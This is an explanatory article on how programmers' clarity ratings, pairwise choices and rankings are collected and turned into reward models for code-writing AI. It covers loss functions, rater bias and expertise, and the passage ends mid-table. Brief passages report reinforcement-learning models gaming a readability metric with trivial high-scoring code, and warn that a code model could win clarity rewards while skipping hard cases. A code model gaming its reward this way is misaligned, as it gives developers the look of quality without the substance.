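# Collecting programmers' judgments of code clarity to train reward models

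## What a clarity judgment is and how it becomes a reward

The large language models behind coding assistants first learn from large amounts of existing text and code. Developers then train them further, partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes answers with high rewards more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from running the program against tests. Another approach starts from programmers' opinions and scores how well people can work with the code.

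A clarity judgment is a programmer's stated opinion on how easy a piece of code, called a snippet, is to read, understand or change. A snippet can be anything from a few lines to a whole class. The programmer, called the rater, may score a snippet, choose between two versions or rank several. A reward model is a separate model that learns from many such judgments to score code that no rater has seen. Its scores then serve as rewards for training the model that writes code.

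### What tests leave out

A test suite is a list of inputs, each with its correct output. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) gives the standard reward as 1 if the program returns the expected output for every input and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on how the code is written. The two Python functions below return the same answer for every whole number, so every test suite gives them the same reward.

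```python
# Version A
def check(number):
    if number <= 0:
        return False
    return (number & (number - 1)) == 0

# Version B
def check(number):
    if number <= 0:
        return False
    while number % 2 == 0:
        number = number // 2
    return number == 1
```

Both functions check whether a number is a power of two. Version B halves the number until it is odd, then checks whether the result is 1. Version A uses the "&" operator to compare the number with the one just below it in binary, keeping only the 1s that both have in the same place. A power of two has a single 1 (8 is 1000), and the number below it has 1s only in the places to the right (7 is 0111), so they share no 1s and the result is zero. Any other positive number shares at least its leading 1 with the number below it, so the result is not zero.

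It is harder to establish how often the difference matters in practice. The research organisation METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 patches, or proposed code changes, by AI systems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each one. Roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, would not have gone into the project. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, which was large. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the same projects had merged. The maintainers rejected some AI patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for more basic reasons, such as failing to fix the issue or breaking something else, so only part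 of the gap concerns clarity. The AI systems also had no chance to revise after feedback, and the newest of them dates from 2025.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes an AI-written compiler patch that deleted an interface the specification required. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere happened to catch the resulting error, but the deletion blocked later development of that part of the compiler.

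Automatic measures of code clarity are of doubtful validity, according to Kadam (2026), who reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving machine-written code in *Beyond Passing Tests*. These measures include linters, which count violations of style rules, and complexity metrics, which count such things as the number of separate paths through a function. In one comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions, complexity metrics carried little information once the researchers controlled for size. In another study, readability scores from language models correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Models trained against a single automatic signal may also learn to game it, and Kadam reports cases in which reinforcement learning produced trivial code that scored well on the measuring tool. Human evaluation is expensive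 but remains the reference in this literature.

### Readability, understandability and maintainability

Programmers use "clear" for at least three properties, and the two versions of the function show how they come apart.

Readability is how easy a reader finds the text of the code to read. Version A is readable because it is short, its indentation is regular, and its one variable has an ordinary English name.

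Understandability is how easily a reader can work out what the code does. Researchers test it with questions or tasks, such as asking which numbers make the function return True. A programmer who doesn't know the binary trick may find Version A easy to read and still be unable to answer.

Maintainability is how easily programmers can change the code without making mistakes. Suppose the function must now check for powers of three. In Version B, a programmer replaces the number 2 with 3 in two places. The trick in Version A doesn't work for powers of three, so even a programmer who fully understands it has to rewrite the last line from scratch.

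In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues describe four lines of Java that fetch a cookie and attach it to a web request. The lines are concise and the names meaningful, but a reader who does not know the library cannot tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might return nothing or raise an error. Understandability therefore depends on what the reader already knows as well as on the code. The researchers measured claimed and demonstrated understanding separately. They asked 63 developers whether they had understood a snippet, and those who said yes then had to answer three questions about it. None of the 121 metrics they tried, including readability metrics, captured either kind of understanding.

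Researchers do not keep to these distinctions. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, examined 95 experiments and found no agreed definition of comprehension. The chosen measure, such as the number of correct answers about a function or the minutes taken to find a bug, often determines what an experiment studies. Wyrich and colleagues treat readability and understandability as different constructs, and adopt an early definition of understandability as the extent to which code's purpose is clear to the reviewer. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) merges the two by defining readability as how easily a person can understand code. The international software quality standard, ISO/IEC 25010, places the ease of analysing and modifying code under maintainability, and Kadam accordingly puts readability there too. A rater asked only "which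 of these is more readable?" could reasonably answer any of the three questions, and the label would not show which one.

### From programs to scores

Clarity judgments can become rewards through the same method developers use for general chat assistants. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this method into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the first model against the reward model's scores. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code-writing models, describes the same method for code and recommends it for qualities that tests and analysis tools miss, such as readability and idiomatic style.

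To collect clarity judgments, developers first sample several programs from the code model for a single prompt, such as "write a function that checks whether a number is a power of two". The programs must all address the same task because a rater might otherwise favour one merely for solving an easier problem. Raters then judge the programs, usually in one of two forms. A rating is a score for one snippet on a fixed scale, most often 1 to 5. A preference pair is two programs for the same task with a label for the preferred one. Which form produces better judgments from programmers is an empirical question.

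Some developers train reward models without raters. *Themis* (2026), a family of code reward models, learned from more than 350,000 preference pairs covering five criteria, and its developers drew pairs from commits, the recorded changes in software projects. Nobody stated which version of the code in such a pair was better, so the label rests on the assumption that the later one is.

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer. After the model processes the prompt and the program, this layer converts its internal representation of the final token (the last unit of text) into a single number, the score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a typical recent example, a model with 70 billion parameters plus one such layer. The scores are meaningless until training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a quantity that is large when the scores disagree with the raters.

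For preference pairs the standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one item. If program A has score a and program B has score b, then

```
P(A preferred) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^-(a - b))
```

The loss for one pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the program the rater actually chose:

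```
loss = -log( 1 / (1 + e^-(chosen score - rejected score)) )
```

If a reward model gives Version B of the function a score of 1.2 and Version A a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula yields a probability of 0.69 that a rater prefers Version B. The loss is 0.37 if the rater prefers Version B and 1.17 if the rater prefers Version A, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31. Training then adjusts the two scores to lower the loss. The strength of the adjustment equals one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so a rater who disagrees with the model here has more than twice the effect on the scores (0.69 against 0.31) of one who agrees.

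Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted probability, as Lambert points out, so adding 5 to both leaves it at 0.69. A score of 1.2 therefore does not mean "clear" in any absolute sense, and because every pair shares a prompt, the data don't determine how scores on different tasks compare. When raters disagree, training favors a moderate gap between the scores. If three out of four raters prefer Version B and all four labels go into training, the average loss is lowest when B's score is about 1.10 higher, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.75. If all four agree, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes.

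*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the model cannot represent ties, assumes consistent orderings (if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C), and reduces every quality to one number. The last weakness is serious for clarity, because a program with excellent names and tangled logic may receive the same score as one with poor names and simple logic, and the score doesn't show why.

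Some reward model developers also ask raters how much better the preferred item is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) multiplied the loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so that strong preferences count more in training. In the example above, a rating of "better" for Version B doubles the loss from 0.37 to 0.74.

Ratings call for a different loss. The reward model tries to predict the rating itself, and the loss is the squared error:

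```
loss = (predicted score - rater's score)^2
```

If the model predicts 3.5 for a program and the rater gives it a 4, the loss is 0.25. If the rater gives it a 2, the loss is 2.25. When several raters score the same program, the prediction with the lowest average loss is the mean of their scores. Here the numbers do have an absolute meaning, at least to the extent that raters agree on what a 4 is. This approach, called regression, also makes it easy to score different qualities separately. One of the models that Wang and colleagues trained on ratings of general assistant answers produces five numbers for each answer, including correctness and verbosity. A developer could likewise give readability, understandability and maintainability one output each, but reinforcement learning eventually needs a single reward, so someone must decide how to weight the three.

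### From scores to a different code model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the code model writes new programs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of program more likely. The score only approximates what people want, so the code model can learn to raise it in ways that nobody wanted. Developers therefore add a penalty that keeps the code model close to its starting point.

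Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the code model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces each program's score in the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the ratio between the program's probability under the current model and its probability under a frozen copy from before training. Lowering the loss then raises the probability of the preferred programs relative to the rejected ones.

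Neither method checks that the program works. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for software, calls execution the most faithful reward wherever tests exist. It advises developers to use preference rewards only for secondary goals and, when possible, to make them conditional on correct execution. A program would then earn a clarity reward only after passing its tests. Otherwise the code model could learn to write simple, pleasant code that leaves out the difficult cases.

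### The assumption about the later reader

Raters judge code as they read it, often within minutes and without intending to change it. The reward is meant to help programmers who later have to change the code. The procedure therefore assumes that a rater's opinion measures a property that matters to those programmers.

Some evidence supports this. Scalabrino and colleagues cite a study in which six graduate students carried out 44 maintenance tasks, and better structure, better organisation and more self-descriptive code were all associated with less effort. That is a small group, and the finding is more about the qualities of the code than anyone's first impression of it. But Wyrich and colleagues point to evidence that readability and understandability do not necessarily correlate, and in some experiments readers misjudged how hard code would be to work with.

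The later programmer may also be a machine. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, had AI coding agents do sequences of three maintenance tasks on real Python projects. They ran each later task twice, once on top of the human developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own. Across 1,996 comparisons, the agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. This gap came mainly from inherited code that already failed earlier tests. Where the inherited code passed every earlier test and the next task was still unsolved, the agents did about as well as on the developers' code (2.7 points better, with a 95% interval from 0.5 worse to 6.1 better). On this evidence, the way an agent writes working code does not measurably hinder an agent that later maintains it, which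 weakens the case for a clarity reward wherever agents do all the maintenance. But the sequences were short, the projects were small (a median of 1,744 lines), and no human maintainer took part.

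## Ratings, pairwise choices and rankings

Developers can ask programmers for a score for each snippet, a choice between two snippets, or an ordering of several. Each form of question yields different information about the same code. Suppose a rater sees Versions A and B of the power-of-two check together with a third version, which writes the number in binary and counts the 1s:

```python
# Version C
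def check(number):
    return number > 0 and bin(number).count("1") == 1
```

A rater might score code snippet A at 2 for clarity and snippets B and C at 4. These scores place A well below the other two but leave B and C tied. Making the rater choose between B and C breaks the tie but doesn't show how much clearer the rater finds the chosen snippet. If the rater ranks all three (B, then C, then A), developers get three preference pairs from one answer, but they still don't learn how far apart the snippets are.

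### Ratings

Researchers collected the classic clarity ratings to build automatic readability metrics. For *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer asked 120 computer science students in 2008 to score 100 Java snippets from 1 to 5 (most readable). Every student scored every snippet, for a total of 12,000 judgments.

A tool cut the snippets from five open-source projects by fixed rules. Each snippet contains exactly three consecutive simple statements, such as assignments, function calls or returns, plus any comments, blank lines, function headers or loop headers before or between them. No snippet spans two methods, and the average length is 7.7 lines. Buse and Weimer wanted snippets short enough that they could trace a score to particular features, such as line length, but long enough for a rater to form an opinion. They left out the surrounding program so that the scores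 would reflect low-level details of the text and not the difficulty of the underlying problem.

All 120 students saw the snippets in the same order, so any effect of order is the same for everyone and averaging their ratings doesn't remove it. For example, a tidy snippet may look better because it follows a very messy one. Showing each student the snippets in a different random order would remove this distortion from the average.

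Dorn, in *A General Software Readability Model*, worked on a much larger scale and looked at code as people see it on a screen, including its colours and the shapes of its blocks. *Automatically Assessing and Improving Code Readability and Understandability* (Scalabrino, 2019) describes the resulting dataset of 360 snippets, 120 each in Java, Python and CUDA, a language for programming Nvidia's graphics chips. In each language, a third of the snippets have about 10 lines, a third about 30 and a third about 50. Dorn collected ratings from 5,468 people, 1,800 of whom worked in industry.

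Some snippets in both datasets are fragments that would not compile on their own. Scalabrino wanted to test measures that need a complete method, such as how much vocabulary a method's blocks share, and so built a third dataset from whole Java methods of 10 to 50 lines. Four open-source projects supplied 13,044 candidates, too many for people to rate, so an algorithm picked 200 that differed from one another as much as possible on all the features under study. This variety helps a metric learn from few examples, though it probably also gives unusual methods more weight than they have in ordinary code. Scalabrino invited 30 students to rate all 200 methods from 1 (very unreadable) to 5 (very readable). Nine finished, and the fastest took about two hours.

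Researchers converted the scores in each of these datasets to a yes-or-no label. Buse and Weimer averaged the 120 scores for each snippet and split the snippets at 3.14, the dip between the two clusters the averages formed. Scalabrino split at 3.6, the average over all 200 methods. A snippet averaging 3.3 would therefore count as readable in the first dataset and unreadable in the second. Splitting at 3.6 also gives methods averaging 3.7 and 4.9 the same label, while it separates two that average 3.55 and 3.65. Readability researchers needed two classes because their metrics were classifiers. A reward model can learn from the average scores directly, so developers who reuse these datasets should use the scores instead of the labels.

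The choice of snippets also affects what a model can learn. Scalabrino trained classifiers on each dataset using the features Buse and Weimer proposed, such as line length and the number of identifiers per line. The classifiers labelled 81.0% of snippets correctly on Buse and Weimer's fragments, 78.6% on Dorn's snippets and 72.5% on the whole methods. The datasets also differ in raters and cut-offs, so length and completeness may not explain the whole drop. Still, features that work for seven lines without context may not work well for a complete function.

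Buse and Weimer took their snippets from existing projects, as did Scalabrino, and each snippet does a different job. A low score may mean that the code was badly written or that the problem was hard, and the rating doesn't show which. Short snippets reduce this ambiguity but don't remove it. Reward-model data avoid it if the programs all perform the same task.

### Pairwise choices

The main argument for pairwise choices is that people use rating scales differently. Suppose a generous rater scores Version B at 5 and Version A at 4, while a strict rater scores them at 3 and 2. The two agree on which is better and by how much. If both raters score both versions, the averages (4 and 3) preserve the order. But in a large collection each rater usually sees only part of the code. If the strict rater scores only B and the generous rater scores only A, then B gets a 3 and A gets a 4, so A ranks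 higher even though both raters think B is better. A pairwise choice avoids this problem because the same person judges both versions.

Buse and Weimer reasoned in the same way. They had given the students little guidance on what a 2 or a 4 meant, so they counted two raters as agreeing whenever both scored one snippet above another, even if the numbers differed. Their results fit the argument, since individual students matched the most common score only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.18) but ordered the snippets moderately like the average student (a rank correlation of 0.55). But these statistics measure different things, and no student in the study compared two snippets directly.

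Developers can correct some of the distortion in ratings afterwards, for example by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores. This works only if each rater has scored enough snippets for the average to be reliable, and if strict and generous raters saw code of similar quality.

Pairwise choices don't record how much clearer one version is than the other. A rater who finds Version A much less clear than Version B and a rater who finds it slightly less clear both produce the label "B preferred". Developers can recover some of this information by asking how much better the preferred version is, or by collecting several raters' choices on the same pair, since a 3–1 split implies a smaller gap than a unanimous vote.

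Pairs drawn from a single prompt can't show how a program's clarity compares with that of programs for other tasks. This matters less in reinforcement learning, where the code model's programs are compared with others for the same prompt. It matters a great deal if a developer wants to keep only the clear functions from a large body of existing code, because that requires a score that means the same thing for every function.

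### Rankings

A ranking extends the pairwise choice to more versions. A rater who orders k versions implies k(k−1)/2 preference pairs, so three versions give 3 pairs, four give 6 and eight give 28. Developers can train on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, or they can use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater first picks the best of all the versions, then the best of those left, and so on. If the reward model gives the three versions scores a, b and c, then

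```
P(B first, C second, A third) = e^b / (e^a + e^b + e^c) × e^c / (e^a + e^c)
```

Suppose the Plackett–Luce model assigns scores of 0.4 to A, 1.2 to B and 0.9 to C. The probability that B ranks first is 0.46, the probability that C then ranks ahead of A is 0.62, and the probability of the whole ranking is their product, 0.28. If all three scores were equal, each of the six possible orders would have a probability of 0.17.

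Counting pairs overstates how much a ranking contributes. If a rater misreads one of eight programs and puts it last, seven of the 28 pairs may be wrong for the same reason. Seven raters who each judged one of those pairs would be unlikely to all make that mistake. The rater must also keep all the programs in mind at once, which is easy for three one-line functions and much harder for eight functions of 50 lines each. Small sets may therefore work better for ranking longer code.

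### A comparison on matched data

Wang and colleagues tested whether ratings or pairwise choices produce the better reward model in their work on HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of judgments about general assistant answers. Earlier comparisons had used different prompts, answers and raters for the two forms, so any of these could have caused a difference in the results.

In the matched data, raters saw a prompt with two answers. They scored each answer on five qualities, including helpfulness, on a five-point scale, then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to the reverse, and wrote a justification. Three to five raters judged each pair. Wang and colleagues averaged the three judgments closest to one another and rounded the result. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three judgments differed too much and the 22% whose average rounded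 to no preference, which left 7,118 pairs.

They then trained reward models from the same base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and the reward model succeeds if it scores the better one higher. The overall score is the average accuracy across four categories. One of them, Chat-Hard, pairs good answers to general questions with great ones.

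| What the reward model learned from | Overall (%) | Chat-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Pairwise choices, strength ignored | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Pairwise choices, strength as a required gap | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Pairwise choices, strength as a weight | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted pairwise choices | 93.7 | 85.7 |

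The best model trained only on ratings and the best one trained only on pairwise choices differ by 0.3 points overall, which is too little to recommend one form over the other. The use of the strength of a preference made more difference. A developer can use it to weight the loss, or can subtract it from the gap between the two scores:

```
loss = -log( 1 / (1 + e^-(chosen score - rejected score - strength)) )
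```

Suppose again that Version B scores 0.8 above Version A and that the rater called B "better", a strength of 2. Weighting the loss by the strength gives 0.74. Subtracting the strength from the gap gives 1.46, because the loss is then low only when the gap is well above 2. Subtraction assumes that one step on the rater's scale equals one point of reward, and nothing in the data supports that. On this benchmark it did no better overall than ignoring strength.

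The best results came from using both kinds of judgment. Wang and colleagues trained a model on helpfulness ratings, then on weighted pairwise choices, and it scored 93.7. Moving the model's parameters further in the direction that the second stage had moved them raised the score to 94.1. The data support their suggestion that the two kinds of judgment contain complementary information. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Converting ratings into pairs by comparing scores cannot recover those preferences, and in early experiments Wang and colleagues found that such pairs trained rather weak models.

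The raters scored both answers before choosing between them, so they chose with their own scores in mind. The strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores correlate at 0.90, but some of that agreement may come from raters keeping their choices consistent with their scores. Raters who only compared the answers might have chosen differently.

These results may not all carry over to clarity. RewardBench contains coding prompts, but the better answer there is the correct one, which tests can already establish. Chat-Hard is closer to a choice between two working programs, since both answers are acceptable and one is better. In that category, ignoring preference strength gave 80.3%, against 84.2% for helpfulness ratings. However, some of Chat-Hard's "correct" preferences come from GPT-4, not from people. The finding about strength probably holds for code too, because it concerns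 the loss function more than the subject matter. The near-tie between ratings and choices is less certain to hold, because it depends on how reliably people can place an answer on a five-point scale. Programmers may find that harder for clarity than raters found it for helpfulness.

The reward models trained on ratings gave scores that mostly stayed within the training range of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The most accurate model trained on pairwise choices gave scores from −33.50 to 2.65 on the benchmark's answers. Ratings are therefore more practical for filtering code by an absolute standard, an advantage that the accuracy figures don't reflect.

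### What the question says

Whichever form they choose, developers also have to decide which quality to ask about. Buse and Weimer deliberately left readability undefined to capture the students' intuitions, but students who clicked on a help link learned that it is their "judgment about how easy a block of code is to understand". If readability concerns the text and understandability concerns its meaning, this is a definition of understandability. Scalabrino, who explicitly separates the two properties, asked students how readable each method was. The two datasets may therefore have measured somewhat different things, even though they use the same word and scale.

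Asking developers what they mean by these words doesn't settle their meaning. In interviews about code quality, Börstler and colleagues (2023) found that developers most often named documentation, structure and readability as the properties that make code comprehensible. These developers treated readability as one of several causes of comprehensibility, whereas Buse and Weimer treat the two as the same in their help text. Börstler and colleagues conclude that some of the properties developers consider most important lack clear definitions and are difficult to capture.

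The wording of the question could change which of the three versions of the power-of-two check a programmer picks. A programmer asked which version is easiest to review might pick C, because it is a single line and a reviewer who knows what `bin` does has little left to check. The same programmer might pick B if asked which is easiest to maintain, because A and C both depend on binary notation.

A more specific question leaves less room for interpretation. A developer could ask, "Which version would you rather change so that it checks for powers of three?" The answer applies only to that kind of change, though, so a reward model trained on such answers might learn little about code that people mostly read. Developers can also ask about each property separately, as Wang and colleagues did with their five qualities. The extra ratings did not raise overall accuracy in their experiment (92.4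 against 93.0 for helpfulness alone), but they do show developers which quality a high score reflects.

A rater who sees one function by itself can judge its names and layout, but cannot tell whether the names match those in the rest of the project or whether the function repeats one that already exists. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some patches for ignoring a project's conventions, a fault that raters cannot see in an isolated snippet. Removing context made sense for Buse and Weimer, who were studying local features, but a developer training a reward model for work on real projects has reason to include it, at least for properties such as maintainability. Raters will then need longer for each judgment.

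### Ties and written reasons

Raters need some way to answer when two programs that pass their tests are equally clear. Wang and colleagues did not allow ties, because they wanted to discourage fence-sitting and make raters look for small differences. Raters could decline to pick a winner only by declaring that neither answer was valid, when both were so bad that picking one was pointless. For code, a developer can avoid most such cases by running the tests first and showing raters only programs that pass.

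A forced choice doesn't always produce a real preference. If two of three raters say the first answer is slightly better and the third says the second is, the average rounds to zero. Wang and colleagues dropped such pairs because they might add noise, but this discards evidence that the two answers are about equal. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer keeps that evidence. The average Bradley–Terry loss for a tied pair is then 0.77 if the scores differ by 0.8 and 0.69 if they are equal, so training pulls the scores together. This may be worth doing for judgments of clarity, since a code model should not be rewarded for differences that programmers don't care about.

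Forced choices can also reflect habits unrelated to quality. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, raters preferred the second answer 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or raters may have favoured whatever they read last. Developers can cancel out a preference for position by showing each pair in both orders to different raters.

Raters' written reasons did not improve training in one test, though they might be expected to clarify vague labels. Wang and colleagues had a language model read both answers, write a comparison and then name the winner. Models trained on the raters' full justifications reached 88.1% on RewardBench, while models trained only to name the winner reached 90.0%. Both did worse than the ordinary reward models. The justifications were free-form and covered only about 6,600 tasks, and the researchers expect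 that more structured guidance or a different domain could change the result.

Written reasons can also show that raters interpreted the question differently, a benefit these accuracy figures don't measure. If one rater prefers Version C "because it's shorter" and another prefers B "because I can see what happens at zero", the two were answering different questions, and developers can rewrite the question before paying for thousands more answers. A small trial with written reasons may be enough for this, after which raters can give only their choices.

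### Hints that move the rating

Information that raters see before or beside the code can change their scores. Psychologists call this the anchoring effect. People who see an initial number adjust away from it too little, even when the number is irrelevant.

Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2021), in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, tested the effect on 43 software engineering students. For each of three Java methods, students wrote down what it would return for five inputs and what its documentation said it should return. Next to the code was a made-up "understandability" value from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). One group saw a 4 beside every method and the other saw an 8 (the groups had 20 and 23 students). To make the value believable, the researchers first showed everyone an easy example marked 1 and a hard one marked 9, and told students who asked that experts had developed the metric.

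After each method the students rated its difficulty on the same scale. Those who saw a 4 gave an average rating of 5.1, and those who saw an 8 gave 6.9. The gap was 1.29 standard deviations (95% interval 0.61 to 1.97), which is large by the usual conventions. Both groups averaged 0.37 on a test of understanding, scored from 0 to 1, that combined speed and correct answers. Every student saw a value, so the experiment can't show whether the 4 lowered ratings, the 8 raised them, or both. The result is worrying because the students had just spent time working out what the code did. A rater who only reads a snippet has less knowledge of the code to weigh against the hint.

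The value stood beside the code throughout, an unusually prominent hint. In *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022) moved it into the introduction to the task. They recruited 206 students and 50 professionals, including six researchers, for an online experiment. Each person rated either an easier or a harder Java snippet from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Before seeing the code, some read that an expert system had rated it 3 out of 10, others read that it had rated it 8, and a third group read nothing about a rating. The researchers gave no definition of understandability because they doubted that developers share one.

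The hint shifted the ratings, but by less than the code itself did. Its standardised effect was 0.165 (95% interval 0.071 to 0.265), against 0.418 for the difference between the two snippets. Among students who read the harder snippet, the average rating was 4.67 after the low hint, 5.25 with no hint and 6.22 after the high one. The pattern was less clear for the easier snippet, with averages of 2.56, 4.0 and 3.25 in the same order and a median of 2 in every group. Wyrich and colleagues suspect that ratings of simple code cluster at the bottom of the scale, leaving little room for a hint to change them. They found no difference between students and professionals, but there were few professionals per condition, and only two in one of the six.

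Hints to raters do more harm to reward-model data when they vary from snippet to snippet. If every rater reads the same instructions, a remark that the code is "fairly easy" may shift all the ratings in roughly the same direction and leave their order mostly intact. Showing a complexity score or a language model's suggested rating beside each program is worse, because the raters' scores would drift towards the ones shown. The reward model would then partly learn to imitate the metric or language model while appearing to have learned from people.

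Both experiments used ratings of single snippets. In a pairwise choice, a hint about the difficulty of the task applies to both versions, so it should affect the result less. A hint attached to one version, such as a label saying AI wrote it, could still bias the choice. METR hid AI authorship from its maintainers, and developers can do the same with preference pairs.

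## Who the raters are and whether expertise changes the judgment

Most people who have rated code for researchers were students. Students gave all the ratings in Buse and Weimer's dataset and in Scalabrino's, and only about a third of Dorn's raters worked in industry. Students also took part in about 90% of experiments on understanding code between 2010 and 2019, according to *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026).

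A reward model trained on these judgments learns what students find clear. Professionals maintain most commercially important code, so the model's developers need to know whether students and professionals would prefer the same programs.

### How students and professionals differ

Professionals and novices read code differently, according to the experiments that Arvan and colleagues review. Eye tracking shows that novices tend to read code from top to bottom, while professionals jump to the parts that matter for the program's purpose. Professionals focus on what each unit does and how objects interact. Novices focus more on the code's structure and the literal meaning of individual statements, and irrelevant code distracts them more easily.

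These experiments tested reading, not preference, but they make it plausible that the two groups prefer different code. A novice who reads Version A of the power-of-two check line by line has to work out what the "&" operator does to two binary numbers. A professional who has seen the trick recognises it at once, and may find it clearer than the loop in Version B.

Other evidence suggests that the difference is often small. Feitelson argues in *Considerations and Pitfalls for Reducing Threats to the Validity of Controlled Experiments*, a review of methods for studying code comprehension, that students and professionals often give the same relative results. Professionals usually perform better, but both groups do better on the same version of the code. That is encouraging for preference pairs, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. But these results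 concern performance on tasks, and the groups' opinions could differ even where their relative performance does not. Feitelson also cites evidence that experienced developers name things differently from inexperienced students, which suggests that taste changes with practice.

The line between students and professionals is blurry. Some students already work as programmers, and a student about to graduate is much like a professional in the first months of a job. Samples of students also leave out self-taught programmers. Fewer than 54% of the developers in a 2021 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, said they had learned to code at a school. Feitelson therefore recommends classifying people by work experience and warns against using older students as stand-ins for experts. Researchers have done this so often that "expert" has no consistent meaning. In his table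 of definitions, the top group consists of doctoral students in one study and industry professionals in another.

### Five engineers rank eight methods

Arvan and colleagues wanted to know which of the measures that researchers take from students match the judgment of professionals. Nobody has an objective measure of how hard code is to understand, so they used the agreement of experienced engineers as their reference. They asked the engineers for a ranking because people compare two things more consistently than they score one.

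The code came from popular open-source Java projects. Arvan and colleagues kept only methods of 18 to 22 lines that used nothing beyond Java's standard library, so that readers would not need to know the project. Eight methods remained after they removed near-duplicates. One checks whether a project name is valid, and another computes an angle from two coordinates. They deleted the documentation and any comments that might give away answers, but kept the original names.

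They invited about 30 engineers to apply and ended up with five. The criteria were at least three years of Java, a promotion to a more senior role and experience mentoring junior engineers, but they accepted one person who had not reported a promotion. Four of the five had 10 to 20 years of professional experience, and the fifth had more than 20.

The five worked by the Delphi method, a procedure that doctors and forecasters use to reach a group judgment when nobody can look up the right answer. Each expert answers alone, reads the others' answers and reasons without knowing who wrote them, and then revises. Anonymity keeps a senior member from swaying the rest by rank. Here the procedure took three rounds:

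1. Each engineer described what every method does, explained how hard it was to understand, ranked all eight (ties were possible) and justified the order.
2. Each engineer saw the others' rankings and justifications, along with a list of the points on which they conflicted, and ranked the methods again.
3. The engineers argued about the remaining conflicts in an anonymous online forum, with a moderator who kept out of the substance, and could change their rankings at any time.

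Nobody had to agree. Arvan and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common:

```
W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))
```

Here m is the number of raters, n is the number of items, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's total rank and the average total. If five engineers rank eight methods identically, the totals are 5, 10, 15, ..., 40, so S is 1,050 and W is 1. In the last round, the totals ran from 5.5 for the easiest method to 39 for the hardest, and W was 0.93 after a small correction for ties.

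The eight methods form 28 pairs, which give a second view of agreement:

| Round | Kendall's W | Pairs with full agreement | Pairs where some engineers saw a tie | Pairs in direct conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 13 | 2 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 17 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 21 | 3 | 4 |

The published final rankings contain a fifth direct conflict. Two engineers found method 4 easier than method 5, two found it harder, and one called them equal. The engineers otherwise disagreed mostly about the middle of the ranking, and all five placed the same two methods at the easy end.

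For reward-model data, the first round is more informative than the last because raters who label preference pairs normally work alone, as the engineers did in round 1. In that round, at least two of the five engineers directly contradicted each other on 13 of the 28 pairs. W rose later, probably in part because some engineers noticed something they had missed, but others may have moved towards the majority, and the design can't separate the two effects.

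### The same methods in front of 44 students

Arvan and colleagues then gave the eight methods to 44 computer science undergraduates at two American universities, who averaged 3.1 years of Java experience. The students worked on their own laptops in a supervised room, without search engines or AI tools, and each saw the methods in a different random order.

For each method, a student first read the code and then did four tasks in random order. They described what the method does and predicted its output for a given input, such as whether a particular string counts as a valid project name. They also answered a question about syntax, such as whether a certain constant appears in a condition, and rated how hard the method and the task were on two five-point scales. The times, correctness and ratings from these tasks gave 14 measures.

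The researchers averaged each measure over the students, ranked the methods by it, and compared that ranking with the engineers' combined one. They used Kendall's tau, which for rankings without ties is

```
tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs
```

A tau of 1 means the same ranking, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse. These are nine of the 14 measures:

| Measure from the students | Correlation with the engineers' ranking |
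|---|---|
| Time to predict the output | 0.86 |
| Time to predict the output, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Time to describe what the method does | 0.71 |
| Rating of how hard the task was | 0.64 |
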